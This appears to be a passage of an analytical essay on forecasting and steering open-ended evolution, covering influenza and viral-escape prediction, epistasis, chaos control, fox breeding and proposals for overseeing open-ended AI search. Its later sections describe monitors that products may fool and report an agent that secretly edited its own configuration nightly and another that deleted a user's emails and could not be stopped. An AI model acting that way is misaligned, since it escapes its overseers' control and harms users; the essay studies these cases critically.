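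Some earlier models had benefited from hindsight. Łuksza and Lässig took their 49 antibody sites from a survey of mutations that had succeeded between 1968 and 2005. When Huddleston and colleagues used these sites alone, their forecasts were at first better than a forecast of no change, but failed once the forecast period reached 2006. Overall, they did better on only 7 of 23 dates.

Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, followed 120 new H3N2 mutations that had risen to a share of about 30%. On average, their share then stopped rising, and after two months the earlier rise no longer helped to predict what would happen. A mutation's chance of eventually taking over was about equal to its current share, as it would be without selection. A forecaster can therefore expect about 30 of every 100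 such mutations to take over, but has little idea which 30. This is surprising, because hemagglutinin is under strong selection to change. In simulations with selection, the fate of mutations was clearly more predictable, so success in a simulation is a poor guide to success with real H3N2. (Another subtype, A/H1N1pdm, showed a modest upward trend.)

Castro, Bedford and Meyers (2020), in *Early prediction of antigenic transitions for influenza A/H3N2*, found a similar gap. In simulations, they identified about 80% of the successful new variants once these made up 5% of the viruses, up to eight months before the variants became established. With real surveillance data, they identified only 56%. Waiting improves such forecasts but shortens the warning time. In the simulations, a variant typically took about seven months to grow from 1% to 10% of the viruses.

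Accuracy also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, made retrospective forecasts for the years 2005 to 2019, allowing for the usual three-month delay before a sequence becomes public. For clades that already had a share of at least 10%, the errors in the predicted share were:

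| Months ahead | Average error (percentage points) | Largest errors in each direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 31 and 50 |
| 6 | 15 | 52 and 75 |
| 9 | 19 | 67 and 79 |
| 12 | 20 | 78 and 78 |

At every horizon, the model sometimes badly underestimated small clades that went on to grow. Publishing sequences after one month instead of three would halve the spread of errors in estimates of a clade's current share, but would hardly improve the 12-month forecast. A vaccine that is faster to make, such as an mRNA vaccine, would help more, because health officials could choose the strain six months ahead.

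### Escape mutations before they appear

Influenza models start from variants already circulating. EVEscape, which Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, scores mutations that may not have appeared yet. A deep-learning model trained on related viruses estimates whether the virus would still function with the mutation. EVEscape combines this estimate with structural and biophysical information about whether the mutation would help the virus evade antibodies. Its developers used only data from before the Covid-19 pandemic, so they could test it on the pandemic itself.

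Of the mutations the model scored in the top 5%, 33% later appeared in more than 1,000 virus sequences, compared with 15% of those predicted from early laboratory experiments, according to *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*. Adding sequences collected up to July 2022 raised the model's figure to about 40%, but this is partly hindsight, since some of the mutations had presumably already spread by then.

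These are good results for a forecast made before the pandemic, but comparing them with laboratory experiments does not show how much better they are than chance. The chance baseline would be the share of all possible mutations that reached 1,000 sequences. If that share were 10%, EVEscape's choices would be about three times as good as random ones. The threshold is also fairly low, because laboratories have shared millions of sequences. The score does not predict when a mutation will spread or which mutations will appear together, as dozens did in the Omicron variant.

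### Counting the paths

Researchers can use a fitness landscape, which gives the fitness of every genotype, to measure how repeatable evolution would be. Suppose three mutations, A, B and C, can occur in any order, and the fitness of each combination is:

| None | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99 | 102 | 101 | 105 | 100 | 103 | 106 |

There are six possible orders. If selection permits only steps that raise fitness, three of these paths are accessible: B-A-C, B-C-A and C-B-A. If the chance of each step is also proportional to its benefit, the three paths have probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. Their entropy is

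H = −Σ p ln p ≈ 1.01,

where p is the probability of a path. H would be zero if every population took the same path, and ln 6, or 1.79, if all six were equally likely. Here e^H is about 2.7, so evolution is about as varied as if it had 2.7 equally likely paths.

Three mutations, A, B and C, can occur in six orders. If A is harmful without B but beneficial after it, an interaction called epistasis, the three orders in which A comes before B are closed off. This makes evolution more repeatable, but a forecaster has to know about the interaction to predict which paths remain.

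Now suppose the forecaster has measured every genotype except ABC. Adding up the effects of the single mutations and the pairs gives 106, the value in the table, so the forecaster predicts that every population will acquire all three mutations. But if the three also interact jointly, the real value might be 102. Half the populations would then stop at AB and half at BC instead. The entropy would still be 1.01, because it measures how much repeated runs vary, which doesn't depend on what the forecaster knows.

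Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, studied this problem in real landscapes that covered all 32 combinations of five mutations. They used a computer to remove the interactions among three or more mutations, then compared the paths before and after. These interactions contributed little to fitness, but removing them greatly changed which paths were accessible and how likely each one was. They conclude that the effects of single mutations and pairs are not enough to predict the paths.

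Researchers can measure every combination of five mutations, but 20 mutations have more than a million combinations. General rules may not predict the effects of those left unmeasured. Buda, Miton and Tokuriki (2023), in *Pervasive epistasis exposes intramolecular networks in adaptive enzyme evolution*, analysed 41 landscapes from seven enzymes and found that more than 94% of the effects of mutations and their interactions appeared highly specific to the genetic background. A laboratory can measure which single mutations would help the current genotype. These measurements are useful for forecasting the next step, but they gradually go out of date because each step can change the effects of the remaining mutations.

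Predictability also depends on the number of available solutions. *Replaying the Tape of Life* describes an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved resistance to three antibiotics. Resistance to trimethoprim came from mutations in one gene and its control region. These mutations arose in a very similar order in different populations, and fitness rose in jumps. Resistance to the other two drugs involved about a dozen genes, and fitness rose smoothly, but the populations had few mutations in common. Having many available solutions may therefore make the fitness curve easier to predict but the individual mutations harder to predict.

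### Averages and rare products

A statistical law can help people plan their work. If the number of kinds of product in a search follows Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.7, ten times as many products will include about five times as many kinds. A team that inspects one example of each kind can then plan for about five times as many inspections, but it cannot predict from the law whether any of the kinds will be dangerous.

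Lenski's experiment shows how an average can leave out an important event. One population began using citrate, a new source of food, and the researchers had to exclude it from the later fitness averages because their standard test no longer worked for it. The power law continued to describe the other populations fairly well, so someone who followed only that curve would not have known about the change.

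A long safe record is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose a search has generated 10,000 products, all harmless. If every product carries the same independent risk, the rate of harmful products could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, and the next 100,000 products could include about 30 harmful ones. In an open-ended search, even the assumption of constant risk is doubtful, because later products may be of new kinds.

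How much this matters depends on whether the harm accumulates over many products or a single product can cause most of it. A hospital planning beds for the flu season needs a good estimate of the total number of patients, but can tolerate a mistake about which strain infects them. If a single product could do irreversible harm, a list of specific warnings may be more useful than an accurate average, even if most are false. About two thirds of EVEscape's top-scoring mutations did not reach 1,000 sequences, but preparing for all of them could still be worthwhile if the effort were small compared with the harm from missing one that mattered.

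## Steering an open-ended search

Someone who expects a search to produce something harmful can prepare for it or try to steer the search to prevent it. A designer can steer a directed search by changing its objective, but in an open-ended search the designer chooses only the pressures and surroundings under which products arise. Ecoffet and colleagues compare steering an open-ended search to regulating an economy or deciding which research to fund.

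### Three levels of incentives

The 2020 paper separates what the designer wants from what the search rewards and what its products pursue:

- The *ideal objective* is everything the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The *explicit incentives* are the pressures that actually drive the search, such as "survive and reproduce".
- The *agent incentives* are the goals that the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn.

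The explicit incentive in directed search is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, while in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually lead to something good. For example, a researcher who hopes for intelligence might reward only survival, because evolution on Earth seems to have produced intelligence that way.

Ecoffet and colleagues analyse evolution as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive, survival and reproduction, has nothing to do with intelligence, yet evolution produced people. People act on hunger and sexual desire, which led their ancestors to eat and reproduce, rather than trying to maximize their number of descendants. These drives are proxies for survival and reproduction, and they can stop working when the environment changes. In rich countries, obesity and drug addiction kill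 more people than starvation does, and birth control lets people have sex without reproducing.

AI safety researchers usually treat such gaps as failures. Their standard example is a very capable AI that pursues a trivial goal, such as making paperclips, at the expense of everything else. Ecoffet and colleagues accept that such a system seems possible but argue that a gap can also be valuable. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, and people then used it to question their own desires. Love, justice and creativity would look like waste to anyone organizing society purely to maximize reproduction.

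This argument judges the result by human values, which are themselves a product of the gap. Agents that had drifted from any other designer's incentives might approve of their own values just as much. If evolution had a designer who wanted as many descendants as possible, that designer would consider birth control a serious failure. The human case therefore shows that divergence can be good for those who diverge, but not that it will be good for the designer. Ecoffet and colleagues note that agents would be more likely to share our values if some ethical claims are objectively true, a view called moral realism, because capable agents might then reason their way to the same conclusions. But philosophers disagree about moral realism, and an agent might recognise a moral truth without caring about it.

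The gap also affects forecasts. A forecaster who knew only evolution's explicit incentive would expect people to want as many children as they could raise, and would be less likely to foresee birth control than one who studied what people want.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

Prediction and control are each possible without the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but can't change when it happens. A cyclist can stay upright by correcting each wobble, without being able to predict which way the bicycle will be leaning in a minute.

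Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (*Controlling Chaos*, 1990) showed how to do something similar with a chaotic system. Such a system typically has infinitely many repeating paths, or periodic orbits, within the region it moves through. All of them are unstable, so a system that comes close to one soon drifts away.

The doubling rule from the section on chaos is a simple case. The rule doubles a number and drops the whole part, so 1/3 goes to 2/3 and 2/3 goes back to 1/3. A number that starts at 0.334 instead of 1/3 leaves this orbit because its error doubles at every step. Suppose someone can add a small correction at each step. Doubling 0.334 gives 0.668, and a correction of about −0.0013 then moves it to 2/3.

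If the controller can measure each number only to within 0.001, the next number can miss its target by up to 0.002. The controller then measures and corrects again, so the error never exceeds 0.002. Without corrections, a forecast from the same measurement could be off by more than 0.1 after seven steps. If the controller measured only every sixth step, the error could reach 0.064 before each correction, and the corrections would have to be larger. A controller therefore needs to predict the system only until the next correction.

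The full method also works without equations for the system:

1. Record the system's state each time it passes a chosen checkpoint, and use the record to find orbits that it sometimes nearly follows.
2. Pick the orbit with the best performance.
3. Estimate how small deviations from this orbit grow or shrink between passes, and how the orbit moves when someone slightly changes an adjustable setting. This gives a local model, valid only near the orbit.
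4. Wait until the system happens to come close to the orbit.
5. At each pass, choose the setting that should bring the system back towards the orbit.

The wait in step 4 can be long. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for its average length and tested it on the Hénon map, a standard chaotic rule with two variables. For the usual version of that map, the formula implies that cutting the largest allowed correction to a tenth makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Random noise can also knock the system off the orbit, and it then wanders chaotically until it comes close again. The method is still effective if these interruptions are short compared with the periods of control.

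Experimenters soon used the method to switch a physical system between two orbits at will. Timing can be difficult if a system moves faster than anyone can measure and correct it. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with this by calculating each correction one or more cycles before applying it. The controller then has to predict the system over those cycles, so the forecast horizon limits how long the delay can be.

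Chaos can make control easier. Small changes can hold a chaotic system on any of many different orbits, whereas a small change to a system with a stable cycle alters that cycle only slightly. But this kind of control can only select behaviour that the system already shows from time to time. An open-ended search may never return to an earlier state, and holding it on a repeating orbit would stop it from being open-ended.

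### Breeding tame foxes

Breeders also steer by repeated correction. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the procedure. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month by offering it food and trying to stroke it. The researchers scored each fox for tameness when it was seven or eight months old. In the later years, they typically let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, so that any change would come from selection.

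By the sixth generation, some foxes were so friendly that the researchers had to add a new top category, the "domesticated elite". Like dogs, these foxes whimpered for attention and licked people. They made up 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut gives their share as 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

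Breeders can forecast one generation ahead with the formula R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the expected gain in their offspring. Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes react to people. If all of that is heritable in the sense the formula requires, parents that score 10 points above average should have offspring that score about 3.5 points above it. The breeders could then measure those offspring and choose again, so they never had to predict the thirtieth generation.

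The founding foxes, however, came mostly from a fur farm and were already tamer than wild foxes, as Trut herself reported. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes in captivity since the late 1800s. Photographs from the 1920s already show friendly foxes there. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), which Trut co-authored, examined DNA inherited through the mother in 369 farm foxes from North America and Eurasia. All the lineages came from North America, most of them apparently from eastern Canada.

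Lord and colleagues do not dispute that the foxes became much tamer, but they argue that selection mostly sorted genetic variation that already existed, which explains why it worked so quickly. Belyaev's group also tried to breed wild river otters, but few reproduced in captivity and the project ended. The fox experiment is therefore good evidence that breeders can quickly strengthen an existing trait, but little evidence of how quickly they could create a new one.

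The foxes also changed in ways the breeders had not selected for. White patches, for instance, appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones. Belyaev thought that selection for tameness caused such changes by altering hormones and development. Lord and colleagues argue that Canadian farm foxes already had white patches and that chance can cause large differences between small populations. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published response, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for a domestication trait are too strict. Under either explanation, selecting for tameness did not let the breeders control the other traits.

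### Guiding a population along a path

In *Controlling the speed and trajectory of evolution with counterdiabatic driving* (2021), Iram, Dolson and colleagues tried to control a population's whole evolutionary path as well as its destination. They simulated the population on a computer, using fitness values from experiments with an antimalarial drug. Four mutations, each present or absent, gave 16 genotypes, and the drug's concentration determined how well each one grew.

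At any fixed concentration, the population eventually settles into a certain mix of genotypes. If the concentration rises very slowly, the population always has the mix that suits the current dose. If it rises faster, the population lags behind, by nearly 1,500 generations in one simulation.

To remove the lag, the controller adds extra selection while the dose is changing. Let s_i be the normal growth advantage of genotype i over a reference genotype, and let x_i and x_ref be the shares that the two should have at each moment. The advantage needed to stay on the path is approximately

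s_i + d/dt ln(x_i/x_ref).

Suppose we want one of two genotypes to go from 50% to 90% of the population in 100 generations. The logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies must rise from 0 to ln 9, or about 2.2, so this genotype needs an extra advantage averaging 2.2% per generation. The extra advantage stops once the genotype reaches 90%.

With 16 genotypes, a single drug can't give each one the right advantage, so Iram and colleagues chose doses that suited the two most common genotypes. The others largely followed. This meant temporarily raising the dose above its final level. The best schedule shortened the lag by 1,210 generations, and one with a much lower maximum dose still shortened it by 656. Even when the estimates of the mutation rates were badly wrong, the population arrived sooner than it would have without the extra selection.

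The chaotic system, the foxes and the simulated population differ in what the controller must measure and how far ahead the controller must see:

| Case | What the controller measures | When | How far ahead the controller must predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chaotic system | Distance from the chosen orbit | At every pass | One pass |
| Foxes | Reaction to a person | In every generation | One generation |
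| Simulated drug resistance | Growth of each genotype at each dose | Before the run | The whole schedule, hundreds of generations |

Iram and colleagues could plan hundreds of generations ahead because they had a complete list of genotypes and knew how each responded to the drug. A genotype outside that list with a new way to resist the drug could make the schedule useless. They suggest that researchers without such fitness data could first change the conditions very slowly, record how the population responds, and use that record to plan a faster run. This plan would also fail if an important new genotype appeared during the faster run.

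*Steering and controlling evolution* (Lässig, Mustonen and Nourmohammad, 2023) reviews efforts to steer molecules, viruses and cells, for goals ranging from making new molecules to preventing a pathogen from escaping a treatment. To prevent escape, the controller may have to measure a trait that has not appeared yet.

### What became of the 2020 proposals

Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to study control in small systems before it became critical in powerful ones. One of their experiments was to run a search for a while, fork it into copies with different random events, and see how far the copies diverged. Ferguson and Lalejini did much the same in their replays, and found that a population's chance of success can jump while its fitness stays flat. They suggest that further replays could test how the choice of particular parents affected the result, or identify which events caused a population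 to lose its diversity. Such replays would show a designer which decisions are worth controlling.

*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) combined steering with forking. Its main system was Flow-Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life in which patterns compete for a fixed amount of matter. The first step was to measure how differently the parts of a world were moving. If a share p of the matter moves in one way and the rest in another, this variety is 2p(1 − p)D, where D is the difference between the two kinds of movement, and it is zero when everything moves alike. The paper's complexity score then measures how much the record of this variety changes when it is averaged over longer or shorter periods, so a world whose variety never changes scores zero, however varied it is.

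The researchers searched for settings that produced high-scoring worlds, and the settings they found beat random ones. This is a modest success, because the search had selected for the score. It was more informative to continue a world several times from exactly the same state. The copies diverged more if the parts of the world had been moving in more varied ways, and the same was true in two other kinds of artificial world. An observer may therefore be able to tell from the present state when a search is about to become less predictable, which would help in deciding when to check it more often. However, the score does not distinguish welcome complexity from unwelcome complexity.

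Another proposal, from 2020, was to train a controller that takes an exact description of the desired outcome and finds incentives that would produce it. Ecoffet and colleagues cite Evolved Policy Gradients, a 2018 method, as early work in this direction. It evolves the loss function that agents learn from so that they do well at the real task. More recent work has achieved parts of this. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues start from a desired score and search for settings that produce it, and Iram and colleagues' formula converts a desired path directly into selection pressures. Both work only if someone can express the outcome as numbers. The 2020 proposal makes the same assumption, and Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the difficult problem of stating what the designer really wants.

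The most ambitious proposal was to fill a list of wanted niches without ever discovering a good solution in an unwanted one. The suggested test used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution found in each niche, and specified the wanted and unwanted niches in advance. In a simpler version, the goal was to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

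"Without ever" is a very demanding condition. Suppose 1,000 of the candidates a search generates belong to unwanted niches, and a filter examines every candidate. A filter that catches 99% of the unwanted ones will still let about ten through. To have a 95% chance of letting none through, it could miss no more than about one in 20,000. The filter must also judge candidates without running them, although running them is often the only reliable way to learn what they do.

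Avoiding a niche can also keep a search from reaching a wanted one, since useful products often descend from ones that look different. Iram and colleagues propose choosing a path that keeps a population away from problematic genotypes. But their formula applies to large populations with frequent mutations, where many genotypes usually coexist. An unwanted genotype would therefore probably be rare but not absent. This may be enough if harm depends on how common the genotype is, but not if a single copy is dangerous. In 2026 Sheth and colleagues still listed exploration within safe limits as a direction for research.

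Ecoffet and colleagues also proposed letting people guide the search by choosing parents or stopping a dangerous agent. Because human attention is limited, they suggested training a model of human preferences to make some of the choices. The search would then depend on the model's predictions about products unlike any that people had rated.

### Safeguards proposed in 2026

Sheth and colleagues mostly propose safeguards that would keep each step of a search small enough to check. They present these as research directions and do not report any tests.

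One safeguard restricts exploration to behaviour within a small distance ε of behaviour already known to be safe. This limits harm only if harm cannot rise too quickly with distance. If harm rises by at most L per unit of distance, new behaviour can be at most Lε more harmful than the nearby safe behaviour. For example, if L = 2 and ε = 0.05, it can be at most 0.1 more harmful.

These limits add up if every accepted product becomes a new starting point. After 20 steps, the possible increase in harm is 2, so someone has to check the new products along the way. If only the original safe products count as starting points, the search can never move more than 0.05 from them and is hardly open-ended. The measure of distance matters too. In Tierra, one flipped bit could lead to parasites, so a small distance in code could be a large distance in behaviour. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language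 models could judge novelty and risk where nobody can write a formula, but the guarantee would then depend on the model's judgement.

Complexity budgets would limit how much more complicated or unfamiliar each product may be than the last, which would give reviewers a better chance of understanding it. They would not prevent harm from simple products. Tierra's cheaters were much shorter than the original program, so a limit on added length would not have excluded them.

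The remaining safeguards replace a single safety test with continuous evaluation. Monitors that use little compute would check everything the search produces and pass anything suspicious to more capable reviewers. The tests would change as the system acquired new abilities, and testers would try to provoke failures in the whole process, not just in one version of an agent. Until these methods improve, designers could run the search in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and limit its actions in the real world.

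Frequent checks matter as much here as they do in controlling chaos. Sheth and colleagues describe a report that an OpenClaw agent had scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People didn't notice the change in its behaviour for two weeks, and by then the job could have run about 14 times. People also need to be able to intervene. When another agent began deleting a user's emails, the user could not stop it remotely.

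Sheth and colleagues also propose overseers that evolve alongside the system. These could keep up with new products better than a fixed test can, but they would also become part of the environment the search adapts to. If the overseers decide which products survive, those they misclassify as safe will survive too, as happened with the digital organisms that played dead. Testing overseers against old products as well as new ones might at least keep them able to detect earlier tricks, much as training against past opponents reduced cycling in Core War.

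### Must speed, novelty and safety conflict?

Ecoffet and colleagues left open whether a search can be both creative and controlled. They imagined one society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency directs all research. The free society would probably discover more, including better weapons, while the controlled one might discover too little. They did not know how to design a system with most of the benefits of free research and little of its risk.

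Sheth and colleagues make a much stronger claim about safety, the speed of a search and the novelty of its products. They write that "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They call this trade-off structural, but support it with a diagram and an example, not a proof or an experiment.

OpenClaw's public registry of skills, which users can add to their agents, fits the claim that fast growth can outrun safety work. Within 60 days of launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users and the registry more than 5,400 skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry, or about one for every ten or eleven skills. But without a comparison to a registry that grew more slowly, we can't tell whether fast growth caused the vulnerabilities.

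A weaker version of the claim is plausible. Suppose a search produces 50 products a day, each takes two hours to review, and a team has 100 hours a day to review them. The team can just keep up. If the search doubles its output, or if its products become so unfamiliar that each takes four hours to review, half will go unreviewed. If both happen, three quarters will. But a team with 400 hours a day, or with tools that make review four times as fast, could still review everything. The conflict in this example comes from a fixed capacity for review, which people can increase.

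Some systems can also be improved in more than one way at once. In Iram and colleagues' simulation, the better drug schedule brought the population to its target sooner and kept it closer to the chosen path, though it required a higher dose and a lot of prior measurement. This shows that speed and control need not conflict, but with only 16 possible genotypes, the simulation can't show that a search could become faster and safer while remaining very novel. Sheth and colleagues' call for research into better oversight also makes most sense if such research can reduce the trade-off.

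Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views. One is that agents in an open-ended system may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves without outside control. They reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in a longer or less restricted one, and that groups can also amplify failures. Tierra supports their doubt about lasting cooperation, because cheaters soon appeared among its cooperators.

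Others see open-ended search mainly as a safety tool, since it can generate varied attacks that reveal a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues also recommend this use, but point out that the same creativity can produce failures that are harder to predict. Whether open-ended search helps more than it harms probably depends on where people use it. A search that attacks a model in a sandbox carries less risk than one that acts on real email accounts.

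The most sceptical view is that constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or remove what makes the systems valuable, and that too much caution could delay useful discoveries. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad limits on development. This reply is hard to reconcile with their opening position that people must address the risks "before further development". It also answers only the worry about delay. If the sceptics are right that constraints will fail, early analysis would not make them work, though it could still help people decide which systems not to deploy.
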